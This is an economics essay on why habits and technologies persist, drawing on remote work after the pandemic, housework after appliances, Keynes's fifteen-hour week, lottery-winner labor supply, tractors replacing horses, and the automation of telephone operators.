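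People and firms had also bought desks, cameras and software and learned to use them. The expense and effort had helped to keep workers in the office before 2020, but were no longer reasons against staying home once the equipment was in place and people knew how to use it. The stigma of working from home faded as well. An employee who asked to do so in 2019 risked looking less committed than colleagues, but nobody could draw that conclusion when the whole department was at home.

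Of these three reasons, only the investment resembles inertia, and here it favors the new practice. A newcomer with no desk at home would still benefit from what others had learned about remote work and from the loss of the stigma.

The experience also made people better at forecasting their own behavior. Barrero, Bloom and Davis (2021), in *Why working from home will stick*, surveyed more than 30,000 Americans during the pandemic and projected from their answers that 20 percent of full workdays would be at home once it ended. That is very close to the diary figure for 2023 and slightly lower than their own later surveys found. Toffler, writing before almost anyone had tried working from home, correctly predicted that it would appeal to people but was wrong about when it would spread.

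Home workers gain mainly time. According to research cited by Buckman and colleagues, home working in 2021 and 2022 saved full-time workers in 27 countries an average of two hours of commuting a week, including those who never worked at home. Workers spend part of the saved time doing more work for their employers, which is a small rebound.

Commuters learned something similar, on a much smaller scale, from the London Underground strike of 2014. Larcom and colleagues found that lasting changes to people's journeys were more common in areas where the Underground map distorts distances more, which suggests that those commuters had misjudged their options until the strike made them look for alternatives. But the strike moved only a few percent of the affected commuters to new journeys, while the pandemic moved at least an eighth of all American workdays into the home. The pandemic lasted far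 longer than the two-day strike. It also let employees find out what remote work is like when their colleagues are remote too, which none of them could have tested alone. A commuter can try another line on any morning, but an employee who stayed home in 2019 would have learned only what it is like to work remotely while everyone else is in the office.

### A trial of hybrid work

People who enjoy working at home may misjudge whether it harms their work. *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Nicholas Bloom, Ruobing Han and James Liang, 2024) reports a randomized trial at Trip.com, a Chinese travel company that Liang co-founded. The six-month trial began in August 2021 and covered 1,612 graduate employees in Shanghai, including engineers, marketers and finance staff. Employees with odd-numbered birthdays could work at home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while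 the others came in all five days.

Over the six months, 4.8 percent of the hybrid group quit, one third less than the 7.2 percent who quit in the office group. The effect was largest for women, people with long commutes and employees who were not managers. Bloom, Han and Liang found no significant difference between the groups in performance reviews or promotions over two years. Programmers in the hybrid group wrote about as much code as those in the office group.

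They also asked 395 managers how they thought hybrid work affected productivity. Before the trial, the average answer was a loss of 2.6 percent, and afterward it was a gain of 1 percent. These managers had more reason than most to expect a good result, because Trip.com had tested home working in its call center about a decade earlier, and Decker lists that trial among the positive results. They evidently weren't convinced by results from another department, and changed their minds after running their own teams this way.

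Everyone in the trial came in at least three days a week, so it does not show that offices are useless. Decker points out that researchers have run such trials only where output is easy to measure, and one trial of full-time home working found losses, partly because employees learned more slowly on the job. The effects of slower learning might not appear within six months.

### Cities with two stable outcomes

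Some downtowns filled up again while others stayed half empty. Misjudgment alone doesn't explain this difference, because every city should then have changed in roughly the same way once people learned better. *Remote Work and City Structure* (Monte, Porcher and Rossi-Hansberg, 2025) explains it by coordination. In the paper's model, workers are more productive downtown when other workers are there too.

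Workers in the model are either commuters, who go downtown every day, or remote workers, who stay home for a fraction μ of their days. A commuter earns

w(c) = A · N^δ

where A is the productivity of office work, N measures how many people are downtown on a typical day, and δ is how strongly each worker benefits from the others. A remote worker's wage mixes this with z, the productivity of working at home:

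w(m) = z^μ · (A · N^δ)^(1−μ)

Dividing one by the other gives the pay advantage of commuting:

w(c) / w(m) = (A · N^δ / z)^μ

So commuting pays better the fuller downtown is. Something also pulls the other way, because when more people commute, some of them have to live farther out. Monte and colleagues treat the city as a disk of fixed size. Commuters live in an inner disk, whose radius grows with the square root of their number. N grows with that number to the power μ. Combining the two effects in their equations, commuting becomes more attractive as others take it up only if

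μ · δ > γ / 2

where γ is how steeply the burden of commuting rises with distance. (This leaves out the liveliness of downtown and the crowding on the way there, which the model includes but which Monte and colleagues assume cancel out when they fit it to data.) Where the inequality fails, a city has a single resting point. Where the left side is large enough, it can have two.

Two further assumptions affect how a city shifts between commuting and remote work. The first is that switching is costly, since a new remote worker has to set up a home office and a new commuter may have to buy a car or move closer to work. The second is that people have personal reasons for their choice, such as a new baby, so some commute even when few others do.

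A made-up example shows how such a city can get stuck. Suppose it has 100 office workers. Forty always commute, five never do, and the other 55 commute only if more than 60 people are downtown. If 95 people commute, nobody wants to change, and the city can stay that way for decades while video calls steadily improve. Then a lockdown empties the offices. When it ends, the 40 return, but the 55 see only 40 people downtown and stay home, and again nobody wants to change. In a second city, the 55 commute if more than 30 people are downtown, so the return of the first 40 brings them back, and 95 people commute again.

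American cities did split in this way. Monte and colleagues used location data from about 30 million mobile phones to count trips downtown between January 2020 and July 2022. Trips collapsed everywhere at first. In the 663 smallest urban areas, with fewer than 150,000 jobs each, they were back to normal on average by early 2021. In the 25 largest, with more than 1.5 million jobs each, they leveled off at about 60 percent of normal, and in New York and San Francisco at about 40 percent. The house-price premium for living near downtown also recovered in the small cities but stayed down in the big ones.

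Big cities have more desk jobs, but not enough to explain so wide a gap. In the cities whose downtown traffic fully recovered, 34 percent of workers had jobs that they could do from home, compared with 43 percent in the cities that permanently lost at least 40 percent of their downtown traffic. Wages are also evidence against a sudden improvement in remote work. If remote work had suddenly become much more productive, remote workers' wages should have risen relative to other people's, but they barely did between 2018 and 2022.

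The model fits downtowns better than it fits home working as a whole. According to Barrero and colleagues, Americans in the most sparsely populated areas did about 25 percent of their workdays at home between 2021 and mid-2023, far above the national figure for 2019. If small places had returned to their old habits, that number should be much lower. The phone data may have missed the change because only 16 percent of trips in small urban areas went downtown in late 2019, compared with 31 percent in the largest. Most likely, people everywhere learned that home working was better than they had thought, and in big cities the emptier offices then gave them another reason to stay away. SparkyData's *Who still goes to the office* (2026) reports that seven in eight workers in New York still travel to work, and that the drop in commuting was in trips to Manhattan.

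Researchers disagree about whether this left people better off. Monte and colleagues estimate that the cities that switched lost 2.3 percent of their welfare on average, and New York 3.2 percent, because people who stay home ignore the losses their absence causes for everyone else. Another model, cited by Buckman and colleagues, shows a gain of about 2 percent from home working in the United States. That model includes workers' own pay, hours and time spent commuting and grooming, but apparently not what they lose when their colleagues stay away. Whether the overall effect is a gain or a loss depends largely on δ, which is hard to measure. If Monte and colleagues are right, a practice can be stable even when most of its participants would be glad to leave it together.

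### Orders to return

An employer can bring everybody back to the office on the same day, which individual workers cannot do. Several large employers have tried. Amazon required its office staff to come in five days a week from January 2025, and President Trump ordered federal employees back in the same month. Zoom also called its staff in, and its chief executive said the reason was that people find it hard to debate one another on Zoom.

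Return-to-office orders have barely changed the national level of remote work. People worked from home on about 27 percent of workdays at the start of 2025 and about 26 percent in July 2026. Hill (2026), in *Remote And Hybrid Work Aren't Going Anywhere, New Census Data Suggests*, also reports a steady level, about 22 percent of employment. One reason is that the orders in the news are not typical. American employers plan on average for 1.3 to 1.5 days a week at home, about what their workers have done since mid-2022. Another reason is weak enforcement. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2025), in *Tapping Business and Household Surveys to Sharpen Our View*, found that 70 percent of firms do not monitor whether employees meet their on-site requirements.

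Going to the office has also become less useful. In *Remote Work from the Office*, Emanuel and Harrington (2026) surveyed 1,835 college-educated workers in September 2026 about their most recent day in the office. About half had spent it entirely on video calls or working alone, and 71 percent had at least one teammate elsewhere, which is enough to put every full team meeting on video. People attended about one day a week less than their employer asked. At one Fortune 500 company, the share of employees whose whole team is assigned to the same office has fallen from eight in ten before the pandemic to four in ten now. Such teams cannot easily reassemble, because more employees now live far from work. Davis reports that among employees hired since March 2020 at 5,800 mostly small and medium-sized firms, more than 7 percent lived over 50 miles from work in 2023, compared with 1 percent of all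 employees in 2019.

This is roughly what the coordination model would predict, since an order to return does little to make the office more valuable if it doesn't bring teammates together. But inertia also plays a part. Emanuel and Harrington found that 37 percent of respondents had held at least one video meeting that day with people who were all in the same office. Some people now seem to meet by video out of habit, just as people met in person out of habit before 2020.

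### What the workplace kept

Americans still work away from home on 74 to 80 percent of their workdays. In the year to August 2026, 62 percent of full-time employees worked on site every day, 26 percent split the week between home and the workplace, and 12 percent were fully remote.

Most in-person work is done by people who cannot work from home, such as nurses, cooks and bricklayers. Only 37 percent of employees could work from home in 2024–25, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *36.9 percent of wage and salary workers could work at home*. If those employees account for all the days worked from home, they spend between 54 and 70 percent of their workdays at home, depending on which survey is right, and roughly a third to a half at the workplace.

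Employers' rules account for some of the remaining on-site work. Workers who have worked from home would like about half a day more of it each week than they get. In 2023, only 25 percent of self-employed people worked on site every day, compared with 59 percent of employees, although people who want to work from home may be more likely to choose self-employment. Firms in the same industry also set very different rules. In 2022, 45 percent of Honda's job advertisements for engineers in the United States allowed some remote work, while none of Tesla's did.

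But part of the demand for the workplace looks like a lasting preference. Most workers say they would like to work from home 40 to 50 percent of the time, which leaves at least half their time for working elsewhere. They are answering from experience, unlike the commuters who said they would teleport. Nearly a tenth of workers would want extra pay to work from home even two or three days a week. People in their early twenties, who have had the least time to form a habit of going to the office, worked from home less than any other age group in 2022 and 2023. Barrero and colleagues suggest that they have more to gain from mentors and contacts, and that many live in small or shared apartments. Their housing could lead them to work at the office even if they saw no other advantage in it.

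In 2019 Americans did 93 percent of their workdays away from home, but that was poor evidence of what office workers wanted. They went in five days a week partly because they had never tried anything else and partly because everyone else was there. Once they had some experience of remote work and could choose, most wanted to go in two or three days a week.

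## Housework and paid working hours after labor-saving machines

Between 1920 and 1960, American homes acquired gas and electric ranges, refrigerators, vacuum cleaners and washing machines. But in *Time Spent in Housework* (Scientific American, 1974), the sociologist Joann Vanek reported that women without paid jobs spent as much time on housework as such women had some 50 years earlier.

Time studies put the American housewife's week at 50 to 60 hours at both the start and the end of the period when labor-saving machines spread. In *Less Work For Mother?*, published in Invention & Technology, the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argues that the machines removed drudgery, but households used them to do more work and to take back work they had once paid others to do.

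The average housewife spent 5.8 hours a week on laundry in 1925 and 6.2 hours in 1964. Over the same decades, teenagers began changing their underwear every day instead of every weekend, and men gave up detachable collars, so the whole shirt had to be washed. Cowan estimates that by the 1980s a housewife was washing about ten times as much laundry, by weight, as her mother had. If she still spent about six hours a week on it, each pound took about a tenth of the time, and households used the entire saving to have cleaner clothes. This is a rebound effect, as when faster trains led to longer commutes.

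Households also took over work that servants, laundresses and tradesmen had done. Many families, including some very poor ones, had paid a laundress or a commercial laundry, and they stopped once they owned a washing machine. There was one domestic servant for every 11 households in 1910 and one for every 17 in 1920. The loss of servants can explain why well-off women gained no time. But most families had no servant even in 1910, so higher standards must explain more of why women in other households gained no time either.

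The car had a similar effect. As more women drove, grocers, butchers and milkmen stopped delivering, and doctors stopped making house calls. One researcher estimated in 1974 that women spent about a full working day each week on the road and in stores, compared with less than two hours in the 1920s. If total housework time hardly changed, other chores must have shrunk by roughly six hours a week. So the appliances probably did save time, which women then spent on errands.

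Habit explains little of this, since even a woman setting up her first home in 1960 would have found no milkman and neighbors who expected clean shirts. But the work was less necessary than it looked. Cowan reports that housewives with full-time jobs managed with about 35 hours of housework a week. Some of them must have bought more help or had fewer children than women without paid jobs, but much of the remaining difference was work they left undone.

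### The fall in women's housework

The early studies were small and defined work differently. Some counted an hour at the playground as work, and others counted it as leisure. Ramey (2009), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States*, linked the old diary studies to modern surveys to estimate hours for the whole population. Home production by women of prime working age fell by about 6 hours a week between 1900 and 1965, and by another 12 by 2005. Men's rose by 13 hours a week over the century. The average across the whole population increased slightly, presumably in part because children, who do little home production, became a smaller share of the population.

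Gershuny and Harms (2016), in *Housework now takes much less time*, used the original diaries that rural homemakers kept for the Department of Agriculture between 1924 and 1932, while Vanek had used published tables of the same diaries. They reject Vanek's conclusion, but their comparison covers 85 years, including several decades after Vanek wrote. It is strong evidence that housework did not keep expanding indefinitely to offset the time appliances saved, but weaker evidence about the years before 1965.

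Vanek's finding could also hold for housewives but not for women in general, because fewer women remained housewives. Suppose a housewife does 55 hours of housework a week and a wife with a job does 35. The share of married women in the labor force rose from about 25 percent in 1950 to 50 percent in 1980, which would cut the average for married women from 50 hours to 45 even if neither group changed its hours.

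Excluding childcare and shopping, American women aged 25 to 64 did 30 hours of housework a week in 1965, 20 in 1985 and 16 in 2009–10. Men of the same ages went from 5 hours to 10 over the whole period. Men took on 5 of the 14 hours that women gave up, and families either paid others to do the other 9 hours of work or left it undone. In *Is Anyone Doing the Housework?*, Bianchi, Milkie and colleagues (2000) found large declines among women both in and out of the labor force, so women's jobs cannot fully explain the fall.

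Still, paid work was probably the main cause of the decline in women's housework. Women reduced their housework by almost an hour for each additional hour of employment. Most of the appliances were in place well before the steep decline, and 70 percent of homes had a vacuum cleaner by 1960. Afterward, women had better-paid and more respectable things to do with their time. Cowan thinks that machines made it possible to combine a job with running a household, but that most women took jobs because they needed the money.

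Parents also shifted time from housework to childcare. Married mothers did about 8 hours less housework a week in 2009–10 than in 1975, but over 6 hours more childcare. These families did not have more children, so this looks like another rise in standards, though parents say they enjoy childcare more than cleaning.

The decline has largely stopped. In 2025 women averaged 2.38 hours a day on household activities and men 1.58, or about 17 and 11 hours a week, according to WIA Report's *Federal Report Reveals Significant Gender Differences in How Americans Spend Their Day*. These figures cover somewhat more kinds of chores and a wider range of ages than the earlier ones. People still do more housework when they have time for it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that among adults living with children, those without jobs spent 3.1 hours a day on household activities and those with jobs spent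 1.7.

In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, the economist Betsey Stevenson expects AI to affect offices as appliances affected kitchens. She predicts that it will first raise expectations, with more deliverables and faster deadlines, and only later free up time. The comparison is reasonable for AI that helps a worker but less useful for AI that replaces one, since even the best washing machine of 1960 needed somebody to choose what to wash, load the machine and fold the clothes.

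### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high within a hundred years. He expected so little work to remain necessary that people could share it out in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

Keynes's argument depends on dividing needs into two kinds. People feel absolute needs whatever their neighbors have, and Keynes thought growth would soon satisfy these. Relative needs are needs to feel superior to others, and he conceded that they might be insatiable. He still expected most people to turn to "non-economic purposes" once their absolute needs were met.

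The income forecast was very good. Friedman (2015) calculates in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* that American output per person was on track to reach eight times its 1929 level by 2029. The forecast of working hours was bad. The average full-time American workweek fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930 and just under 39 in 1970, and then stopped falling. It was 38.5 hours in both 1980 and 2012.

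Keynes's 1930 prediction of a fifteen-hour week assumed that people would cut their working hours faster than they ever had. Another fall of 22 hours would have brought the week to 25 hours by 2030, and another fall of the same proportion would have brought it to 32.

Working hours have fallen further in some countries than in the United States. The table uses OECD figures compiled in *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026) by JILPT, a Japanese labor research institute. The figures are better suited to comparing hours over time than to comparing countries.

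| Country | 1985 | 2000 | 2016 | Change, 1985–2016 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | 2,093 | 1,821 | 1,714 | −18% |
| Germany | 1,666 | 1,465 | 1,396 | −16% |
| Italy | 1,859 | 1,828 | 1,692 | −9% |
| France | 1,654 | 1,542 | 1,507 | −9% |
| Canada | 1,795 | 1,789 | 1,705 | −5% |
| United Kingdom | 1,613 | 1,526 | 1,541 | −4% |
| United States | 1,882 | 1,880 | 1,822 | −3% |

South Korea's average annual working hours fell by more than 25 percent between 1972 and 2014, according to the World Economic Forum (2016). Databoks' *Mexico, an OECD Country with the Longest Working Hours* reports that Germans worked an average of 1,343 hours in 2023 and Americans 1,799. A fifteen-hour week would come to 780 hours a year. The national averages include part-time workers, so they can fall when more people take part-time jobs, even if nobody's own week gets shorter.

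Keynes's forecast of a 15-hour week looks more accurate if leisure is counted over a lifetime instead of a week. Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, estimates that the hours of leisure and home production a person in Britain could expect over a lifetime rose by 58 percent between 1931 and 2011. AIER, an American economic research institute, calculates that Keynes's forecast implied a rise of about 48 percent in weekly leisure, from 65.5 hours to 97. People took much of their free time as retirement, and saving for it is one reason they cannot work only fifteen hours a week when younger. But some of the gain comes from living longer, not from choosing to work less.

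The think tank Avenir Suisse calculates in *The Figure* that a 20-year-old student today will average about 20 hours of work a week over a lifetime, compared with more than 40 for someone born in 1930. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that people aged 15 and over worked an average of 3.0 hours a day in 2025, a figure that includes weekends, students and retired people. Keynes thought three hours a day would be about right, but he wanted the work to be shared among everyone.

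### Why the workweek stopped shrinking

Friedman's main explanation is that most Americans did not get the income growth Keynes predicted. Median family income, after inflation, grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1947 to 1973 but by only 0.3 percent a year from 1973 to 2012. The hourly wage of nonsupervisory workers nearly doubled in the earlier period, to $21.23 in 2013 prices, but was $20.13 in 2013. This explanation fits the timing better than most others, because the workweek stopped shrinking at about the same time as wages stopped growing. But well-paid professionals did get large raises after 1973, and many of them work longer weeks than other people, so slow wage growth can't explain their hours.

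Higher wages also make free time more expensive, because each hour off costs more in lost pay. This can cancel the effect of being richer. Suppose that someone works h hours a week at an hourly wage w and also gets N dollars a week without working. Suppose too that each doubling of income is worth the same to them. (Stevenson reports that life satisfaction does rise with the logarithm of income, with no clear point at which it stops.) If each extra hour of work is more tiresome than the one before, their well-being is

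U = a · ln(w·h + N) − c · h² / 2

where a measures how much they value income and c how much they dislike work. They do best when

a · w / (w·h + N) = c · h

With no unearned income, this gives h = √(a/c), so hours do not depend on the wage. Someone who works 40 hours a week at $30 an hour would still work 40 hours at $60. But an unearned $100 a week would cut the $30 worker's week to 38.4 hours and reduce their weekly earnings by $49.

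The same model can produce the long decline in hours before 1970 if N is negative, meaning that people must pay a fixed amount for necessities before they benefit from any further income. As wages rise, people need fewer hours to pay for necessities, and the workweek falls toward √(a/c) and levels off there. If that floor is 38 hours, a worker whose necessities cost 48 hours' pay would choose a 69-hour week, and one whose necessities cost 16 hours' pay would choose 47. I chose these numbers to fit the American record, so they aren't evidence for the model, but they illustrate how Keynes could have been right about absolute needs and still wrong about where hours would settle.

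New wants help explain why people still valued extra income. Nobody in 1930 counted antibiotics or air conditioning as needs, because they could not buy them, and clean underwear every day went from a luxury to a basic standard within a lifetime. Keynes expected people to satisfy their absolute needs, but technology kept adding new ones.

Competition for status could keep people at work even without new products. If families want a better house than their neighbors', or a place near the best school, a rise in everyone's income brings them no closer to it. Anyone who cuts their hours alone falls behind, though everyone might be glad to cut them together. Long hours would then be a coordination problem, like the downtown offices that nobody wanted to be the only one to leave. In practice, competition for status is hard to distinguish from new wants, because a family that copies its neighbors'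 new kitchen may simply want a good kitchen.

### Enjoyment, meaning and rules

Work has also become more pleasant, but this cannot easily explain why hours stopped falling around 1970. Friedman notes that almost half of American workers in 1870 were farmers or farm laborers, compared with about 1 percent today. Professionals and managers grew from less than 5 percent of the workforce to more than a third. People who spend the day in a heated office with colleagues they like have less reason to go home early. But the shift to such jobs began long before 1970, and hours kept falling while it was under way.

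Keynes expected people to want some work for its own sake, because "the old Adam" in us would need a few duties to be content. He also dreaded what would happen to people trained "to strive and not to enjoy." His evidence was mostly the idle rich of his day, who he thought had failed badly at leisure.

Stevenson's evidence on meaning is more mixed. Jobs give many people structure, company and an identity, and skilled workers tend to find more meaning in theirs. But low-income workers report a greater sense of purpose after they retire. In a Japanese government survey of *ikigai*, the feeling that life is worth living, volunteering and community life mattered much more than income. People in poor countries are more likely than people in rich ones to say their lives have meaning, but the difference disappears once researchers account for religion.

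Some of the meaning people find in jobs may come from having few other places to find it. American housewives had a similar experience when appliances made their skills less necessary. Betty Friedan described their dissatisfaction in 1963 as the "problem that has no name," and many women found a new role in paid work. People who lost paid work to AI could not all find a new role that way, but the episode suggests that people can become less attached to a role once a better one is open to them. Well-paid professionals may have a lasting preference for work, but for many others the wish to work looks more like a need for company and respect, which a job happens to meet.

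Laws, unions and employers also set hours, and few workers can ask to do their job for only fifteen hours a week. Friedman doubts that institutions explain much, since they were flexible enough to let the week fall by 30 hours and would have had to become rigid suddenly in the 1970s. That objection is fair for the United States, but Germany had much the same machines, and its working hours fell five times as much in percentage terms after 1985. Differences in bargaining, taxes, holidays and part-time work explain that gap more plausibly than differences in how much Germans and Americans enjoy their jobs.

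### Lottery winners and cash transfers

Windfalls are a closer test because they give people money without changing their wage, their boss or the law. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (2017), David Cesarini, Erik Lindqvist and colleagues used official earnings records to follow Swedish lottery players. They compared players who had the same chance of winning, so only luck determined who won large prizes and who won small ones or nothing.

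Lottery winners earned less afterward, by about 1 percent of the prize each year, or roughly $1,000 a year for a $100,000 prize. The researchers estimated that each dollar won reduces lifetime earnings by 17 cents for a person who wins at 20 and by 4 cents for one who wins at 60. The effect was similar for men and women and across levels of education.

Winners' earnings dropped soon after the win and then stayed down by about the same amount. If winners had kept working mainly out of habit, the drop should have grown over the years as the habit wore off, as old habits did among the households that moved between states. But most of the prizes were too small to live on permanently, so most winners still had a financial reason to work.

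Mikhail Golosov, Michael Graber and colleagues (2024), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth and Unearned Income*, found a larger response in American tax records. They compared people who had just won the lottery with people who would win later. An extra dollar of unearned income in a year reduced earnings before tax by about 50 cents, and households with higher incomes reduced their earnings more. The simple model above also gives about 50 cents, but that result depends on its assumption about how tiresome work is. The Swedish and American figures are not directly comparable because they depend on how researchers spread a prize over the winner's remaining years.

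Lottery players choose to play, and a single large prize is unlike a regular income. In Texas and Illinois, the research group OpenResearch gave 1,000 randomly chosen low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years, and gave a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that recipients worked 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week less than the comparison group, and that their employment rate was 2 percentage points lower. Excluding the transfer, their income was about $1,500 a year lower, or 13 cents for each extra dollar they received. They spent more of the freed time on leisure than on anything else, and they did not move into better jobs.

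The trial probably understates the effect of a permanent income, because it lasted only three years and a sensible person would not leave a career for temporary income. In all three studies, however, people with more money worked less, and most kept working.

### When everyone has the money

People may cut their working hours more if a whole country becomes richer at once than individuals do after a windfall such as a lottery win. Free time is worth more when friends and family have it too, which is one reason for weekends. A lottery winner who takes Tuesday off does so while most other people are at work, but a richer country could shorten the week together. Being without a job would also seem less odd.

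Concern for status, by contrast, could make the lottery studies overstate how much less people would work if everyone's income rose. A lottery winner moves up relative to the neighbors and can work less while staying ahead of them. If everyone's income rose, nobody would move up, so people who work to keep pace would go on working. Nobody has measured which of these effects is larger.

A lottery winner can stop working and live on what others produce, but a whole country cannot. If everyone stopped working today, there would be little to buy, and employers would have to raise wages to bring people back. AGI could remove this limit by producing the goods without human workers.

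AGI could also remove the wage. The Swedish and American lottery winners could keep working for the same pay as before, and so could the people in Texas and Illinois. In the model, a lower wage has little effect on the hours of someone who lives on their earnings, but a large effect on the hours of someone with a large unearned income, who can afford to refuse low pay. Someone with $1,200 a week of unearned income would work about 25 hours a week at $30 an hour, but only about 12 at $10, and employers might not offer even $10. The modest responses of lottery winners are therefore poor evidence that people would keep their paid hours after AGI, unless the work still paid well or they wanted to do it anyway.

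## Farm horses, telephone operators and mechanical watches

Travel, office work, housework and paid jobs have all survived in some form, so looking only at them makes persistence seem more common than it is. Farm horses, telephone operators and lift attendants also lasted for decades after machines could do their work, but nearly all of them eventually disappeared.

### How tractors replaced farm horses

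American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Tractors accounted for most of the decline, and cars for some of it. Farmers seem to have been slow to switch. Adjusted for inflation, a mid-size tractor cost about as much in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, but adoption sped up only after 1940.

Several economists concluded that farmers had waited too long to buy tractors. They calculated how large a farm had to be before a tractor cost less than horses, then counted the larger farms that had no tractor. Using this method, Sally Clarke estimated that for every farmer in the corn belt who owned a tractor in 1929, there was another who should have bought one but had not.

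Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, argue that farmers had good reasons to delay replacing horses with tractors. First, tractors kept getting better. Their index of tractor quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, so the same money bought much more work. Nearly all the tractors built before the late 1920s could plow but were poorly suited to weeding between rows of corn or cotton, so many buyers still needed horses. Second, horses take more labor than tractors, which matters little when wages are low. Real farm wages were flat from 1910 to about 1930, fell by half by 1934, and doubled between 1940 and 1950.

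A simplified version of their argument compares the cost of doing a fixed amount of farm work in each way. The tractor is cheaper when

k/q + w·n < h + w·m

where k is the yearly cost of a tractor, q is how much of the work it can do, h is the yearly cost of enough horses to do all of it, w is the hourly wage, and n and m are the hours of labor needed with tractors and with horses. Suppose that the tractor costs $600 a year and needs 300 hours of labor, while the horses cost $400 and need 800 hours. At 30 cents an hour the horses are cheaper, by $640 to $690. At 60 cents the tractor is cheaper, by $780 to $880. If a better tractor can do twice as much work, its cost for this job falls to $300 and it wins at any wage.

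In the full model, farmers choose the most profitable mix of tractors, horses, labor and land each year. The model leaves out habit, learning and difficulty getting credit. Given actual wages and prices, it closely tracks the number of tractors from 1910 to 1960. When Manuelli and Seshadri held wages at their 1910 level, the model predicted about 30 percent too few tractors in the late 1950s, and it predicted far too few when they held tractor quality at its 1910 level instead.

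The close fit is somewhat less impressive than it looks. Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of the model's parameters to match the data for 1910 and 1960, so only the path in between tests the model. They also used five-year averages of prices, which smooth out changes much as cautious farmers would. The model fits the data on horses less well, because horses disappear faster after 1940 in the model than they did in reality. Farmers may have kept aging horses because they had already paid for them or were fond of them. So inertia could have delayed the disappearance of the last few million horses, but it isn't needed to explain why tractors took decades to spread.

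Each farmer decided when to replace horses with a tractor, and paid for any delay through extra feed and wages. World markets largely set crop prices, so farmers who kept horses too long could not charge more to cover the cost, and neighbors with tractors could outbid them for land. This competition favored whichever method was cheaper, so it would also have hurt farmers who bought tractors before they cost less than horses to use.

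Americans still keep several million horses, mostly for riding, shows and racing. People who take up riding today never plowed with a team, so this is a lasting preference and not a leftover habit. But the preference isn't for farm work, and nobody could have estimated its size by counting plow horses in 1920.

### Why AT&T kept its operators

Early telephone users told an operator whom they wanted to reach, and the operator connected the call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1889 Almon Strowger invented a switch that connected calls automatically. AT&T, which dominated the American telephone business, installed its first dial telephones in 1919. It did not finish replacing local operators until 1978, on Santa Catalina Island off California.

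Strowger offered his system to Bell, which did not reply, according to an economic history article from the Richmond Fed, a regional arm of the American central bank. Bell's managers thought operators were flexible and intelligent and gave callers a level of attention no machine could match. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor improved the service.

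Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute part of the delay to how much of the business was organized around operators. Operators timed calls, wrote the billing tickets and helped callers who did not know a number. Callers gave an exchange name and four digits, and they could not dial the name until AT&T added letters to the dial. The company also had to rewire or replace its exchanges, print new directories, distribute new telephones, teach the public to dial and get regulators to approve new prices.

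Their model shows how this can stop a company from automating even one simple task. Suppose that every activity in the company, such as billing, involves its own task and also call switching. Automating either one saves α/2, and there is a benefit β when both use the same kind of technology. With a starting cost of 1, each activity then costs

- 1 − β if people do everything,
- 1 − α/2 if the company automates only the switching,
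- 1 − α − β if it automates everything.

If α is 0.2 and β is 0.15, these costs are 0.85, 0.90 and 0.65. Automating only the switching leaves the company worse off, while automating everything leaves it much better off if the savings cover the cost of all the new equipment. This is a coordination problem inside a single company, and a manager who changed one department at a time would never solve it.

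It can't be the whole explanation, though. After Bell's original patents expired in 1894, thousands of independent telephone companies entered the business. They were nearly newcomers in the sense used earlier, since they started without operators and could have built their systems around Strowger's switch. Only a handful did over the next 25 years, mostly for small rural exchanges where it was hard to staff a switchboard around the clock. The early machines were apparently not good enough for most companies, new or old.

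By 1917 automatic switching matched operators on speed and accuracy, and AT&T recommended it for large cities. City size mattered because doubling the number of subscribers roughly quadruples the possible connections between them, so big cities needed more operators per subscriber, and better ones. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities that Feigenbaum and Gross studied had at least some dial service, compared with 31 percent of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7 percent of the smaller ones. The remaining delay was mostly in small towns, where operators still coped well. The Depression and a wartime copper shortage added some years.

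Managers of the regional Bell companies decided when each exchange would switch to dial, and callers had no say. Some were upset at having to dial their own calls, but since a whole exchange changed over at once, nobody found out how many would have paid extra to keep an operator. Callers bore much of the cost whether calls were handled by operators or by dial equipment. Regulators set rates that allowed AT&T a certain return on its capital, so it could ask for higher rates when its wage bill grew, and it often raised rates to pay for dial equipment too.

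AT&T had 79 percent of American telephones by the early 1930s and was usually the only provider in a city, so rivals put little pressure on it to automate. This lack of competition may explain some of the delay. Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to automate its exchanges and Australia from 1912 to 1991, but the state ran the telephones in both countries, so neither case shows what competition would have done. Feigenbaum and Gross suspect that competition might even have slowed automation by leaving each company with too few subscribers to justify the equipment. That is possible in small towns, but in a large city AT&T would have found it hard to ignore a rival with a cheaper and faster service.

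### What happened to the operators

The national change took almost 60 years, but in each town the telephone company moved the wires from the switchboard to the new machines in a few minutes, usually after two or three years of preparation. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses newspaper reports and company records to date these changes, and census records to follow the workers. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent. The timing could be almost arbitrary. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, switched in 1939.

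National employment figures hid most of this.

| Year | Operators in the telephone industry | Operators at other employers | Share of telephone-industry operators who were young, white, American-born women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1910 | 73,000 | 2,400 | 72% |
| 1920 | 135,000 | 5,700 | 69% |
| 1930 | 182,000 | 22,800 | 59% |
| 1940 | 153,000 | 41,200 | 28% |

In 1940, the United States had more telephone operators than in 1920, even though 60 percent of Bell telephones were already on dial. The telephone network had grown, hotels and hospitals had hired operators for their own switchboards, and telephone companies still needed people for long-distance and emergency calls. The operators' ages were a better sign than their total number that automation threatened the job. Telephone companies had largely stopped hiring the young women who used to fill these jobs, and the remaining operators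 were growing older.

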